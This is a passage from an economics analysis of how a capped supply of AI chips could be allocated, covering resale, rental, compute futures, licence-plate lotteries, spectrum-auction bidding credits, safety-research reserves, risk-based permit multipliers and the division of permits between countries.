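| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,381 | 177 | 1,112 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $2,246 | 221 | 654 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $3,063 | 104 | 545 |

These premiums overstate how far list prices were below the clearing price. Many of the cards came from other manufacturers that charged more than Nvidia's list price for the same chip. The resale market was also small, which raises prices. If only one winner in ten in the chip lottery would consider selling, the resale price would be about $48,200 instead of $40,000, because the few chips on offer would go to the losers willing to pay the most.

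Nvidia's 3060 Ti graphics card cost $100 less than the 3070 in shops but only $61 less on eBay, probably because the two cards mined cryptocurrency at about the same speed. Resale moved cards to people who would pay more for them, and many of those people were miners rather than the gamers Nvidia had designed the cards for.

Retailers also found ways to take the resellers' profit. The American shop Newegg held daily draws for the right to buy a card, and winners often had to buy other hardware they didn't want. Tom's Hardware reported that Newegg once offered a version of the RTX 3080 Ti for $1,770 when the card sold for an average of $1,914 on eBay. After eBay's fee of about 15 percent, a reseller would have received $1,627 and lost money. Nvidia's list price for the 3080 Ti was $1,199, so most of the gain from scarcity had gone to companies between Nvidia and the user.

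Nvidia has tried to screen out miners and resellers. In 2021 it released cards with software that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ether, but it accidentally removed the limit from the first of them with a test driver. In 2025, when its RTX 50 cards were scarce, it invited selected customers to buy one at list price. It considered only people who had created Nvidia accounts on or before launch day, so resellers could not qualify by creating accounts after hearing about the offer. Customers who bought a card could still resell it.

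Screening buyers is much easier in the data-centre market. Nvidia knows its large customers, and a GB300 rack needs so much power and cooling that a reseller must find a buyer with a suitable building. That buyer will also want to know whether Nvidia will repair the machine. Resale is still possible, as the smuggling of export-controlled chips to China shows, but these obstacles make a quick anonymous sale less likely. The resale of gaming cards is therefore useful evidence of how large a premium can get when a vendor holds its price down, but weaker evidence of how many accelerators would be resold.

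### Beijing's lottery and Shanghai's auction

Beijing and Shanghai, which both limit the number of new cars by rationing licence plates, provide a closer test of the harm done by a ban on resale. Beijing has held a lottery since 2011, with about 20,000 plates a month in its early years, and winners may not transfer their plates. The odds of winning fell from one in ten in January 2011 to one in a hundred by the end of 2013. Shanghai auctioned about 10,000 plates a month, and in March 2013 the average bid passed 92,000 yuan, more than the price of many small cars.

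Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, estimated what Beijing lost by not holding an auction. Li needed to know what a plate was worth to each driver, which nobody could observe in Beijing because selling plates was illegal. Shanghai's bids were a poor guide because of the auction's unusual format. Li therefore built a model of car demand from surveys of buyers' incomes and from car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and the nearby cities of Tianjin and Nanjing, which had no limit at the time. The model assumes that sales in all four cities would have followed similar trends without the limits, so the shortfall in Beijing and Shanghai helps to show how much people would have paid for a plate.

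The lottery cost Beijing 30 billion yuan in 2012, or nearly $5 billion. A uniform-price auction would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on subsidies for public transport. With about 240,000 license plates a year, the loss was roughly 125,000 yuan a plate and the forgone revenue about 83,000. The revenue figure is close to what people in Shanghai were bidding, which makes the model more believable.

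A later survey asked people directly what they would pay for a license plate. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* estimates the gain from switching to an auction at about 20 billion yuan, a third less than Li's figure but still large. Some people trade plates despite Beijing's ban. CKGSB, a Chinese business school, reported black-market prices as high as $33,000.

Li's estimate also accounts for an advantage of the lottery. People who will pay the most for a plate tend to buy bigger cars and drive them further, so an auction causes more traffic and pollution than a lottery that issues the same number of plates. Li's 2014 working paper, which put the net loss somewhat higher at 36 billion yuan, estimated that the lottery saved 7 billion yuan in congestion and pollution but lost 43 billion through misallocation.

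The balance could be different for AI chips, because the highest bidder may be the developer whose work most worries the governments that imposed the cap. In the running example, an auction or free resale raises the average value of a chip to its user from $40,000 to $45,000. If each extra $1,000 that a company would pay for a chip came with more than $1,000 of extra harm to everyone else, a lottery without resale would be better, even though it wastes $5 billion by the usual measure. Nobody knows how steeply the harm rises with the bid, whereas Li could draw on estimates of the harm that an extra kilometre of driving does to other people.

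### Renting out what you can't sell

A ban on resale would be much weaker for accelerators than for licence plates, because using a chip, unlike driving a car, doesn't require the user to be present. The owner can keep the chip in its own data centre and rent out the computing time to a developer on another continent.

Suppose a company paid $30,000 for a chip and values its own use of it at $35,000, while a developer values the chip at $45,000. The law forbids a sale, so the company rents the chip to the developer for its whole working life and receives $40,000 after running costs. The company gains $10,000 over what it paid and the developer gains $5,000, the same as if the company had sold the chip for $40,000. Over four years of continuous use, or 35,040 hours, the $10,000 of scarcity rent adds about 29 cents to the hourly price.

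A government could ban rental as well as resale, but cloud companies are in the business of renting out computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them. The government would also have to define rental. A cloud company could run a customer's model itself and charge for the answers, and an inspector would find it hard to distinguish this from renting the customer the chips to run it.

Renting doesn't undo every bad allocation. A developer training a large model needs thousands of chips wired together in one place, so it can't rent them from 500 small laboratories with 16 chips each. Some developers also won't put their most valuable models in a competitor's building. A ban on resale would therefore still cause some waste, but less than Beijing's. Inspectors may prefer rental to resale, since the chip stays at an address they know.

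### How companies rent computing today

In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) reports that executives at AI companies usually buy computing time by calling Amazon or CoreWeave and asking for a price. Shopping around is hard, especially for a customer that would accept several combinations of chips and dates, and this gives the cloud companies more pricing power. Auctionomics, the firm of the spectrum-auction designer Paul Milgrom, was planning an exchange with a company called OneChronos. Customers could bid for packages, such as a certain number of hours on Nvidia's B200 chips or more hours on older H100s at a lower total price. They could also sell time they didn't need, which would make holding a long contract less risky.

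Published prices cover only part of this market. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed neocloud rentals, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples also differ in other ways, so the 29 percent gap doesn't only reflect negotiated discounts.

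Chip rental prices rose during the autumn shortage. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Nvidia may keep to the prices it quotes its customers, but people who rent chips from those customers have no guarantee that their prices will stay the same.

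### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. In August 2026, the exchange operator CME Group announced two contracts on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips. Each covers 730 hours of one chip, an average month. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) provides for monthly contracts up to three years ahead. The contracts settle in cash against an index, so neither side delivers computing time.

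A developer that expects to rent 1,000 H100s next March could buy 1,000 March contracts at $2.74 an hour. If the index rises to $3.24, the developer receives 50 cents for each of 730,000 hours, or $365,000, which offsets its higher rent. If the index falls to $2.24, the developer pays $365,000 but its computing is cheaper. A data-centre owner, or a bank that has lent to one, loses money when rents fall, so it could take the other side. The protection is imperfect because the rent a company pays may not move with the index.

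American exchanges need to satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, before they list compute futures. CME aimed to start trading on 5 October, but by September it was clear that approval would not come in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had questioned why the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026).

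ICE and Architect, exchange operators that compete with CME, were working on contracts tied to other price benchmarks, Chmiel reported in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026). The law firm Cahill noted in *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026) that traders outside the United States could already buy perpetual contracts, which are futures without an end date.

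The CFTC asked the public for advice while it reviewed CME's plans, and had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). Its questions show why approval was slow. CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where companies agree most prices in private and the price of an hour on the same chip can vary widely by provider, region and contract. The CFTC also asks whether a cloud company could move an index by changing its advertised prices or withholding capacity. A company that held 10,000 of CME's contracts would gain $73,000 for every cent it added to the index.

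### What a regulator could learn from rents

Under a cap, a reliable rental price would help a government estimate the scarcity rent, which it needs to set a reserve price for permits. If rental prices rose far more than electricity and other running costs while the vendor's list price stayed the same, the government could infer that buyers at that list price were making a large profit. If futures contracts for the year after next were much cheaper than this year's, traders might expect demand to fall or the cap to end. A sudden drop in rental prices with no drop in demand might mean that someone was making chips outside the cap.

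A regulator's estimate of a chip's earnings would depend heavily on which price index it used. An H100 in constant use brings in about $24,000 a year before costs at $2.74 an hour, and about $30,900 at $3.53. A regulator that used the advertised price to judge what large customers pay could overestimate a chip's earnings by thousands of dollars a year.

Using the index to make policy would also give companies a reason to distort it. If the government promised to release extra permits whenever the index passed $4, cloud companies that wanted more chips could raise their advertised prices. They would lose little revenue, because their largest customers pay privately negotiated prices. An index of completed rentals would be harder to manipulate, especially if the regulator could inspect the contracts.

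### Idle permits and idle chips

A company may hold on to a permit because it expects the price to rise. If a permit sells for $10,000 today and the company expects it to sell for $12,000 next year, it expects to gain $1,500 by waiting, after $500 in interest at 5 percent. Hoarding chips is far more expensive, since a chip ages whether or not anyone uses it. An owner who leaves an H100 switched off for a year gives up around $24,000 in rent. Chips are more likely to stand idle because a building has no electricity yet, or because the owner doesn't want a rival to have them, than because the owner is waiting for a higher price.

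Companies also hoard when they aren't sure of getting another chance to buy. Liu, Li and Shen found that Beijing households entered the license plate lottery at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have without the limit on cars. These changes in timing accounted for more than half of the lottery's total cost. Chip buyers facing a lottery or a long queue would have the same reason to apply before they needed chips. A good rental market would weaken this motive, because a company that waited could rent chips later, and one that got its chips too soon could rent them out.

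An expiry date stops companies from saving up permits, but the government has to decide whether a company must order the chip or receive it by then. If an order is enough, the company can keep postponing delivery. If the chip has to arrive, a delay at TSMC could cancel the permit of a company that did nothing wrong. With waits of up to 40 weeks, as in late 2026, a one-year permit would leave little time to spare. If every permit expired on the same day, any surplus would become worthless at once, as in the first period of the EU's carbon market. Staggering the dates would spread out the last-minute selling.

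A use-or-lose rule takes a permit, or a share of the next allocation, from a company that leaves its chips idle. Similarly, at many busy airports an airline must use a take-off slot at least 80 percent of the time to keep it for the next season. Airlines have sometimes flown nearly empty planes to keep their slots. A company could disguise an idle chip even more easily, by running pointless computations on it. An H100 uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $700 a year, which a company would gladly pay to protect a permit worth $10,000.

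The government could check that chips are installed and connected, which is harder to fake than useful work, but owners could still run them without doing anything useful. It could instead charge a fee for each month a permit goes unused. At $200 a month, holding a permit for a year would cost $2,400, so the company that hoped to make $1,500 would sell or use its permit. A hyperscaler that was keeping permits from a competitor might still pay the fee.

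## Limits on buyers, reserved shares and safety conditions

Suppose two rivals want the same chip. Company A would get $38,000 of value from using it, and would also protect $5,000 of its existing profit by keeping the chip from company B. B would get $41,000 of value from using it. A will bid up to $43,000, so it outbids B, even though B would get more value from using the chip.

Whether that is wasteful depends on why A would lose the $5,000. If competition from B would force A to cut its prices, A's customers would gain what A lost. The chip is then worth $41,000 to society if B gets it and $38,000 if A does, so A's win wastes $3,000. But if B would lure customers away without serving them any better or more cheaply, $5,000 of its $41,000 is money A would have earned anyway. The chip then adds only $36,000 if B gets it, so A should have it. The bids are the same in both cases, so an auctioneer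 can't tell which one applies.

### When losers care who wins

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how a seller can make the most money when bidders care which of their rivals wins. Its opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country would buy them. Ukraine sold them to nobody but was still paid in 1994, with $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons.

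In the model, a seller has one object. Each bidder places a value on owning it and expects a loss if a rival gets it, the size of which depends on the rival. The seller warns each bidder that if it stays away, the object will go to the rival it fears most, so bidders will pay to take part even if they don't expect to win. The seller takes each bidder's value, subtracts the losses its win would cause the others, and sells to the bidder with the highest result. If every result is negative, the seller keeps the object and charges everyone.

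Suppose three AI developers each value a batch of chips at $2 billion, and each would lose $1.5 billion if either of the others got it. A sale brings in at most $3.5 billion, which is the $2 billion the chips are worth to the winner plus the $1.5 billion loss it avoids. If the seller keeps the chips, each developer pays $1.5 billion to stop the others from getting them, for a total of $4.5 billion. The developers could save that money by boycotting the sale, but any one of them could then break the boycott and buy the chips for slightly less than $2 billion.

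A government could hardly threaten companies this way, and a dominant vendor that tried would invite an antitrust case. The model also has only one object for sale. In an auction of a million permits, a company that buys one more takes it from whichever bidder was closest to dropping out, who may not be a rival. Bids to exclude a competitor are more plausible if three or four developers want most of the chips.

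Jehiel and colleagues also consider bidders who privately know how much harm their winning would do to others. That harm doesn't change what a bidder is willing to pay, so the seller can't learn it from the bids and has to rely on the average harm instead. An auction of AI chips would likewise reveal which developer expects the most profit but not which is the most dangerous.

### Large traders in a permit market

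A large company can distort a permit market without trying to hurt anyone. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one company big enough to affect the price. The main result of Hahn's model, as Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, is that the distortion disappears only if the company's free permits exactly match what it would use in a competitive market. If it gets more, it sells too few in order to keep the price up. If it gets fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down. This is another exception to the independence property, under which the first owner of a permit doesn't matter.

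Suppose again that one hyperscaler accounts for 40 percent of chip demand at every price, the list price stays at $30,000, and the government gives away a million permits. In a competitive market, the hyperscaler would use 400,000 of them.

| Hyperscaler's free permits | Competitive trade | Most profitable trade | Permit price | Misallocation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Buys 200,000 | Buys 143,000 | $9,050 | $68 million |
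| 400,000 | None | None | $10,000 | None |
| 600,000 | Sells 200,000 | Sells 143,000 | $10,950 | $68 million |

If companies can save permits from year to year, giving a large company too many does more harm than giving it too few. In a simulation Montero reports, a large company that started with all the spare permits raised the total cost of cutting pollution by 28 percent, while one that started with none raised it by 7 percent. A large buyer struggles to hold the price down because small companies expect the price to rise later and keep their permits until then.

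Other economists have argued that a large company might also withhold permits to raise its competitors' costs. Montero isn't convinced that this would noticeably change how it trades. A company that cuts its own output to raise the price of its product also needs fewer permits, so it has more to sell. In his example, this cancels the motive to withhold them. But he also cites a study by Kolstad and Wolak arguing that Californian power companies used the nitrogen oxide permit market to help push up electricity prices.

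### A maximum share per buyer

A government could limit how many permits one company may hold. Suppose it auctions the million permits and sets the limit at 25 percent. The hyperscaler gets 250,000 instead of 400,000, and other buyers take the rest. The permit price falls from $10,000 to $7,500, which reduces government revenue by $2.5 billion.

The limit also causes a misallocation loss of about $470 million, measured by bids, because 150,000 chips go to buyers who would pay an average of $3,125 less for each. But if more than $3,125 of the hyperscaler's bid per chip was meant only to keep rivals from expanding, and their expansion would have lowered prices for customers, the limit does more good than harm.

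From 1994 until the start of 2003, the FCC limited how much mobile spectrum one company could hold. In most areas the limit was 45 megahertz out of about 180, which left room for at least four companies. The FCC relaxed the limit in 2001, then abolished it and began judging each deal separately. Within three years of the limit's end, mergers had reduced the six national carriers to four. This suggests the limit had been preventing mergers, although the carriers also had other reasons to merge.

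A limit on each buyer's share can eliminate competition in an auction with few buyers. If five hyperscalers were the only serious bidders and each could hold at most 20 percent of the permits, each would get 20 percent without outbidding anyone, and the permits would sell at the reserve price.

Renting is a bigger problem, because a hyperscaler that has reached its limit can rent chips from a neocloud, and a developer can rent from five cloud companies that are each below their limits. To stop one developer from dominating, the government would have to limit the computing power a company uses instead of the chips it owns. A limit on ownership would still give developers more cloud companies to choose from, and Nvidia's reported support for smaller clouds may have the same aim.

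### Reserving permits for newcomers

TIW, a Canadian company backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, bought the British government's reserved 3G licence for £4.4 billion. Vodafone paid almost £6 billion for a licence with slightly less spectrum. The difference of about £1.6 billion is a rough estimate of what the reservation cost the government, and probably too high, since newcomers also bid up the other licences. The new operator, 3, opened in 2003 and competed with the established companies until it merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025.

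A phone company needed only one reserved licence to operate for two decades. A company buying AI chips would need new permits every year, so a government would have to decide when it no longer counts as a newcomer. If a neocloud lost access to reserved permits once it reached 10,000 chips, it might stop at 9,999 or split into two companies to keep that access.

Reserving a modest number of permits costs little. Suppose newcomers account for 10 percent of demand at every price and would win 100,000 permits in an open auction. If the government reserves 150,000 for them, the reserved permits sell for $5,000 each and the others for about $10,560. Revenue falls by roughly $280 million, and the misallocation loss is about $140 million.

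The difference between the two prices is more dangerous, because a large company that gets reserved permits through a front company saves more than $5,500 on each one.

### Bidding credits and front companies

A bidding credit is a discount on a winning bid. With a 25 percent credit, a start-up that values a permit at $9,000 can bid up to $12,000, because it would pay only $9,000. It can therefore outbid a hyperscaler that values the permit at $11,000, which wastes $2,000, the difference between the two valuations. In open bidding, the start-up wins at about $11,000 and pays $8,250. Without the credit, the hyperscaler would have won and paid $9,000.

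But a credit can also raise revenue. If the hyperscaler values the permit at $15,000, it wins with or without the credit. The credit raises the price it pays from $9,000, the most the start-up would otherwise bid, to $12,000, because the start-up can bid higher.

American spectrum auctions show how far a company will go to get the discount. In 2014 the FCC offered 25 percent off to companies with annual revenue below $15 million. Two new companies, SNR and Northstar, together bid $13.3 billion, won 702 of the 1,614 licences and claimed $3.3 billion in credits.

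Both companies had formed within two weeks of the application deadline and had no revenue, according to the D.C. Circuit's *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017). Their money came from the satellite television company DISH, which had annual revenue of $13 billion. DISH indirectly owned 85 percent of each, managed their operations and coordinated bids with them.

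The FCC decided that DISH controlled both companies and refused the credits. The two companies paid full price for some licences and defaulted on the other 197, according to Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC’s ruling*. Their first penalty payments came to about $516 million. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, said the three companies had "made a mockery" of the programme for small bidders, according to RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms*.

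The case shows how hard it is to define a front, because a start-up needs an investor, and a large investor will want some say in how the start-up is run. In 2017 the court agreed that DISH controlled the two companies but ruled that the FCC should have warned them that they might get no chance to change their agreements. The FCC refused the credits again, and the court upheld that decision in 2022, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Dish Network Loses Challenge to FCC Ruling in $3 Billion Dispute* (2022).

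The government never paid the credits, but it didn't resell the abandoned licences until June 2026, when they made up most of the sale, according to Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*. Bids in that sale were high enough that DISH's parent company, EchoStar, didn't have to make up a shortfall.

Bidding credits have helped honest small bidders less than the number of winners suggests. In 2026, two of them won one licence each and saved a combined $541,250, according to the FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026). The auction raised $3.57 billion. In a 2022 auction, 77 percent of the 63 winners qualified for small-business or rural credits, Next TV's *T-Mobile Cleans Up in FCC’s 2.5-GHz Spectrum Auction* reported. But T-Mobile won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences sold, according to TelecomLead's *FCC concludes 2.5 GHz spectrum auction fetching $427 mn*.

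### A reserve for universities and safety research

Universities and safety researchers, like hospitals, may bid less than their work is worth to the public. Suppose the government gives them 20,000 of the million permits and auctions the rest. The auction price rises from $10,000 to $10,200, which almost makes up for the revenue lost on the free permits. Government revenue falls by only $4 million, and other buyers bear most of the cost.

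Even with free permits, the universities would still have to pay for the chips. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $600 million, and buildings and electricity would add to that. The government could cover these costs from the auction revenue, or run the chips itself and give researchers computing time.

Computing time would also be harder to resell, though a university with 1,000 free chip permits could still lease its chips to a cloud company. The rent might pay for good research, but the chips would serve the same customers as if there had been no reserve. There is a precedent in the 2022 auction, which covered a band that the FCC had once reserved for education. Many of the schools and universities that held licences had leased them to others by 2019, when the FCC opened the band to commercial use.

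How much computing should go to safety research is a separate question. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible for that work the next year.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that devotes 50 percent of its computing to making its AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its total computing doubles every six months, and after 18 months its AI outperforms top human experts. Gan sets the chance of losing control of AI along the way at 75 percent. The figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate.

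Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, but with diminishing returns. If s is the percentage of computing spent on it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

y = ½ + ½ × √(s/5)

Half the learning happens without any dedicated computing, for instance by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

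Suppose the developer takes computing from customers until they lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of all computing to safety research then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the research early cuts it to 51 percent. The best schedule Gan finds starts with over a third of all computing in safety research and falls to 5 percent by the midpoint of the AI's progress. Early research helps more because its findings protect against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less when the models they give up are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

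The developer could instead take the computing from its work on capabilities. That gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that becomes free when the capability work is finished. Which source is better depends partly on how much computing the developer already uses for capabilities. In Gan's model, the developer should take computing from capability work if that work's share is above 64 percent. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. That suggests taking computing from capability work, though the 73 percent also includes free users and some safety research.

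Under a chip cap, the government can't choose as precisely which buyers give up chips for a reserve. If it set aside 100,000 permits for safety research, the price of the remaining permits would rise to $11,000, and buyers who value a chip at $40,000 to $41,000 would drop out. If developers racing to build the most powerful models value chips more than that, they would keep theirs, and most of the computing for the reserve would come from ordinary customers.

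Gan's results also assume that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic's estimate that safety gets about 6 percent of its research computing is based on best-effort labels for a single week. Some research is both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A developer that wanted reserved chips would label as much of its research "safety" as it could.

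### Charging more for weaker safeguards

A government could also make access to chips depend on how safely a developer works. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests selling the latest AI chips only to companies that accept oversight of their most advanced models. This would affect only a few companies, each of which trains such a model once or twice a year. The condition is all-or-nothing, so a company that meets the minimum standard gains nothing by exceeding it.

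*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

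Christoph's permits cover training, but the multiplier could also apply to permits to buy chips. Suppose half the demand comes from developers with a multiplier of 1, who need one permit per chip, and half from developers with a multiplier of 2, who need two. Each chip has a list price of $30,000, and the government auctions a million permits.

Without multipliers, permits would sell for $10,000 and each group would get 500,000 chips. With them, permits sell for $8,000. Including permits, the safer developers pay $38,000 per chip and buy 600,000, while the others pay $46,000 and buy 200,000. A developer that buys 20,000 chips with a multiplier of 2 could save $160 million by earning a multiplier of 1, which gives it a strong reason to improve its safeguards.

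Total output falls to 800,000 chips because the riskier developers use up permits twice as fast. The government could issue 1.33 million permits to bring output back to a million, but if every developer then earned a multiplier of 1, output could rise to 1.33 million. To prevent that, the government would need a separate limit on the number of chips.

Christoph compares his multipliers to the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Those rules had a similar problem, because many banks held too little capital against assets that the rules treated as safe. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators responded by adding a minimum capital requirement that ignores risk weights.

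A dominant chipmaker could also make the multipliers useless. In the example, a single seller would earn the most by raising its price to about $43,300. Buyers would then want 667,000 chips, which would require exactly a million permits, and the permits would be free. Needing two permits per chip instead of one would add no cost, so both groups would pay the same price and get the same number of chips. A reserve price of $5,000 per permit would restore the difference, because a developer with a multiplier of 2 would always pay at least $5,000 more per chip than one with a multiplier of 1.

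### Who measures the risk

Inspectors can't measure a developer's risk as directly as they can count its chips. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls the computing power used to train a model a very imperfect proxy for its risk, and says regulators shouldn't use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A model's capabilities are a better guide, though still imperfect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the danger increasingly depends on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly become outdated. That favours rating a developer's safeguards as a whole over rating each model.

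Timing is another problem, because a developer needs chips before it trains a model. Evaluators would have to set its multiplier based on its previous model and its plans. Many chips also go to cloud companies that rent them to dozens of developers. A cloud company could buy chips at a multiplier of 1 and rent them to a developer with a multiplier of 2, unless the government adjusted the permits each time the chips went to a new renter.

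Evaluators would also face pressure. If developers chose and paid them, an evaluator who gave a client a multiplier of 2 could cost that client $160 million and would probably lose its business. The government could assign evaluators and pay them from permit revenue, but it would still need people who understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the developers.

Christoph concedes that computing power isn't the same as harm, and that his permits would have to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also expects it to be hard to define which training runs are high-stakes, stop developers from splitting a run to stay below the threshold, and keep governments from using the monitoring to spy on private research. He notes that carbon markets took years to adjust, and argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none.

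That argument is stronger for carbon than for AI risk. A factory's emissions reading may be a few percent off, but an evaluator could rate the more dangerous of two developers as the safer one. In the example, the more dangerous developer would then pay $38,000 per chip and the safer one $46,000, so the permits would steer chips towards the developer they were meant to restrain.

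## Dividing the supply between countries

Governments that agreed on a worldwide cap would probably each want to run their own auction or queue, so they would first have to divide the permits among themselves. The split would determine how many chips each country's companies could get without buying permits from abroad, and which treasury would collect the money from an auction. Plan A's dividend, for example, depends on how many permits the American government can sell. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead leaves the split to the chipmakers by presuming approval for sales between members.

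### Chip stocks, income, population or bargaining

Dividing the permits by each country's current stock of chips would favour the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress (IFP), 2026) estimates that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A government that expected the rule would rush to build data centres before the chips were counted, as companies would under grandfathering.

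China's share of the stock is harder to estimate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States could have seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. The table divides the American 75 percent by seven to estimate China's share, then compares the result with the shares other formulas would give, using approximate figures for each country's share of world GDP and population.

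| Basis for dividing a million permits | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | 750,000 | 110,000 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 260,000 | 170,000 |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| Population | 40,000 | 170,000 |

GDP is a rough guide to how many chips a country could use, but China would get more than the United States if GDP were measured at purchasing power parity, and less if it were measured at market exchange rates. Dividing permits by population would mainly transfer money from countries that buy permits to countries that sell them. If American companies wanted 750,000 chips a year and permits sold for $10,000 each, they would have to buy 710,000 permits from abroad for $7.1 billion a year. India would get about 180,000 permits and could sell most of them until it had more data centres.

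Governments would probably bargain over their shares and then pick a formula to justify them. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would do badly under every formula in the table. But the cap could hardly work without TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, so their governments could demand more than the size of their countries suggests.

A single world auction would let companies from every country bid for the same permits. Governments would still have to divide the revenue, but they could do so by population, for example, regardless of where the chips went. They would also have to accept the auction's result. A government that feared falling behind could subsidize its companies to outbid foreign ones, and the permits would then go to the country most willing to spend public money.

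### When permits can cross the border

Suppose the running example's buyers are in two countries. Country A has three-quarters of the demand at every price and country B has one-quarter, but the countries have agreed to take 500,000 chips each.

Each $1,000 cut in the price raises demand by 75,000 chips in A and 25,000 in B. For buyers in each country to want 500,000 chips, the price has to fall from $50,000 by about $6,700 in A and by $20,000 in B. Without trade, the clearing price is therefore about $43,300 in A and $30,000 in B.

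If A had 750,000 chips and B had 250,000, the clearing price would be $40,000 in both. The equal split leaves 250,000 chips in B that would be worth more in A. The difference in value is $13,300 for the first of these chips and falls to zero for the last, averaging about $6,700, so the equal split loses about $1.7 billion in value.

Trading permits would recover it. Suppose the seller keeps its list price at $30,000 and each government auctions its own permits. Without trade, permits sell for $13,300 in A and for nothing in B, because buyers in B want exactly 500,000 chips at the list price. If companies can buy permits in either country, A's companies buy 250,000 from B and every permit sells for $10,000. The table shows who gains, in billions of dollars.

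| | Without trade | With trade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's treasury | 6.67 | 5.00 | −1.67 |
| A's chip buyers | 1.67 | 3.75 | +2.08 |
| B's treasury | 0 | 5.00 | +5.00 |
| B's chip buyers | 5.00 | 1.25 | −3.75 |

Both countries gain, A by about $400 million and B by $1.25 billion. But B's chip buyers lose heavily, because they now compete with richer companies abroad, and would lobby against the trade. B's government could compensate them and still have money left.

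Once permits can cross the border, the split no longer affects where the chips go, but it still affects how much each treasury collects. If the countries had agreed on 750,000 and 250,000 from the start, A's treasury would collect $7.5 billion and B's $2.5 billion, so each extra permit a negotiator wins brings that country's treasury $10,000.

All this assumes the chipmaker doesn't change its price. If a single seller charged $40,000 in both countries, neither treasury would collect anything from its auction. The seller's home country could at least tax the company's profits. A country without a major chip designer should therefore care about the reserve price as much as its number of permits.

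### Why a government might refuse to trade

B gains an average of $5,000 on each permit it sells to A. If B's government thinks each chip that moves to A does more than $5,000 of harm to B's security, it should not sell the full 250,000. It might still sell some, since the first permits would come from companies that barely want their chips. A's government would worry that B could stop selling after A's companies had built data centres that needed the permits.

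Refusing to trade wastes less than 4 percent of the $45 billion that the chips could be worth. Governments that regard each other as military rivals would probably accept that loss. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, even though Chinese companies would have paid well for them.

A ban on trading permits doesn't stop companies from renting chips. A developer in A could use chips in B over the internet, which would recover much of the $1.7 billion and defeat the purpose of the ban. American export controls had the same gap until November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence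 Technology*, 2026).

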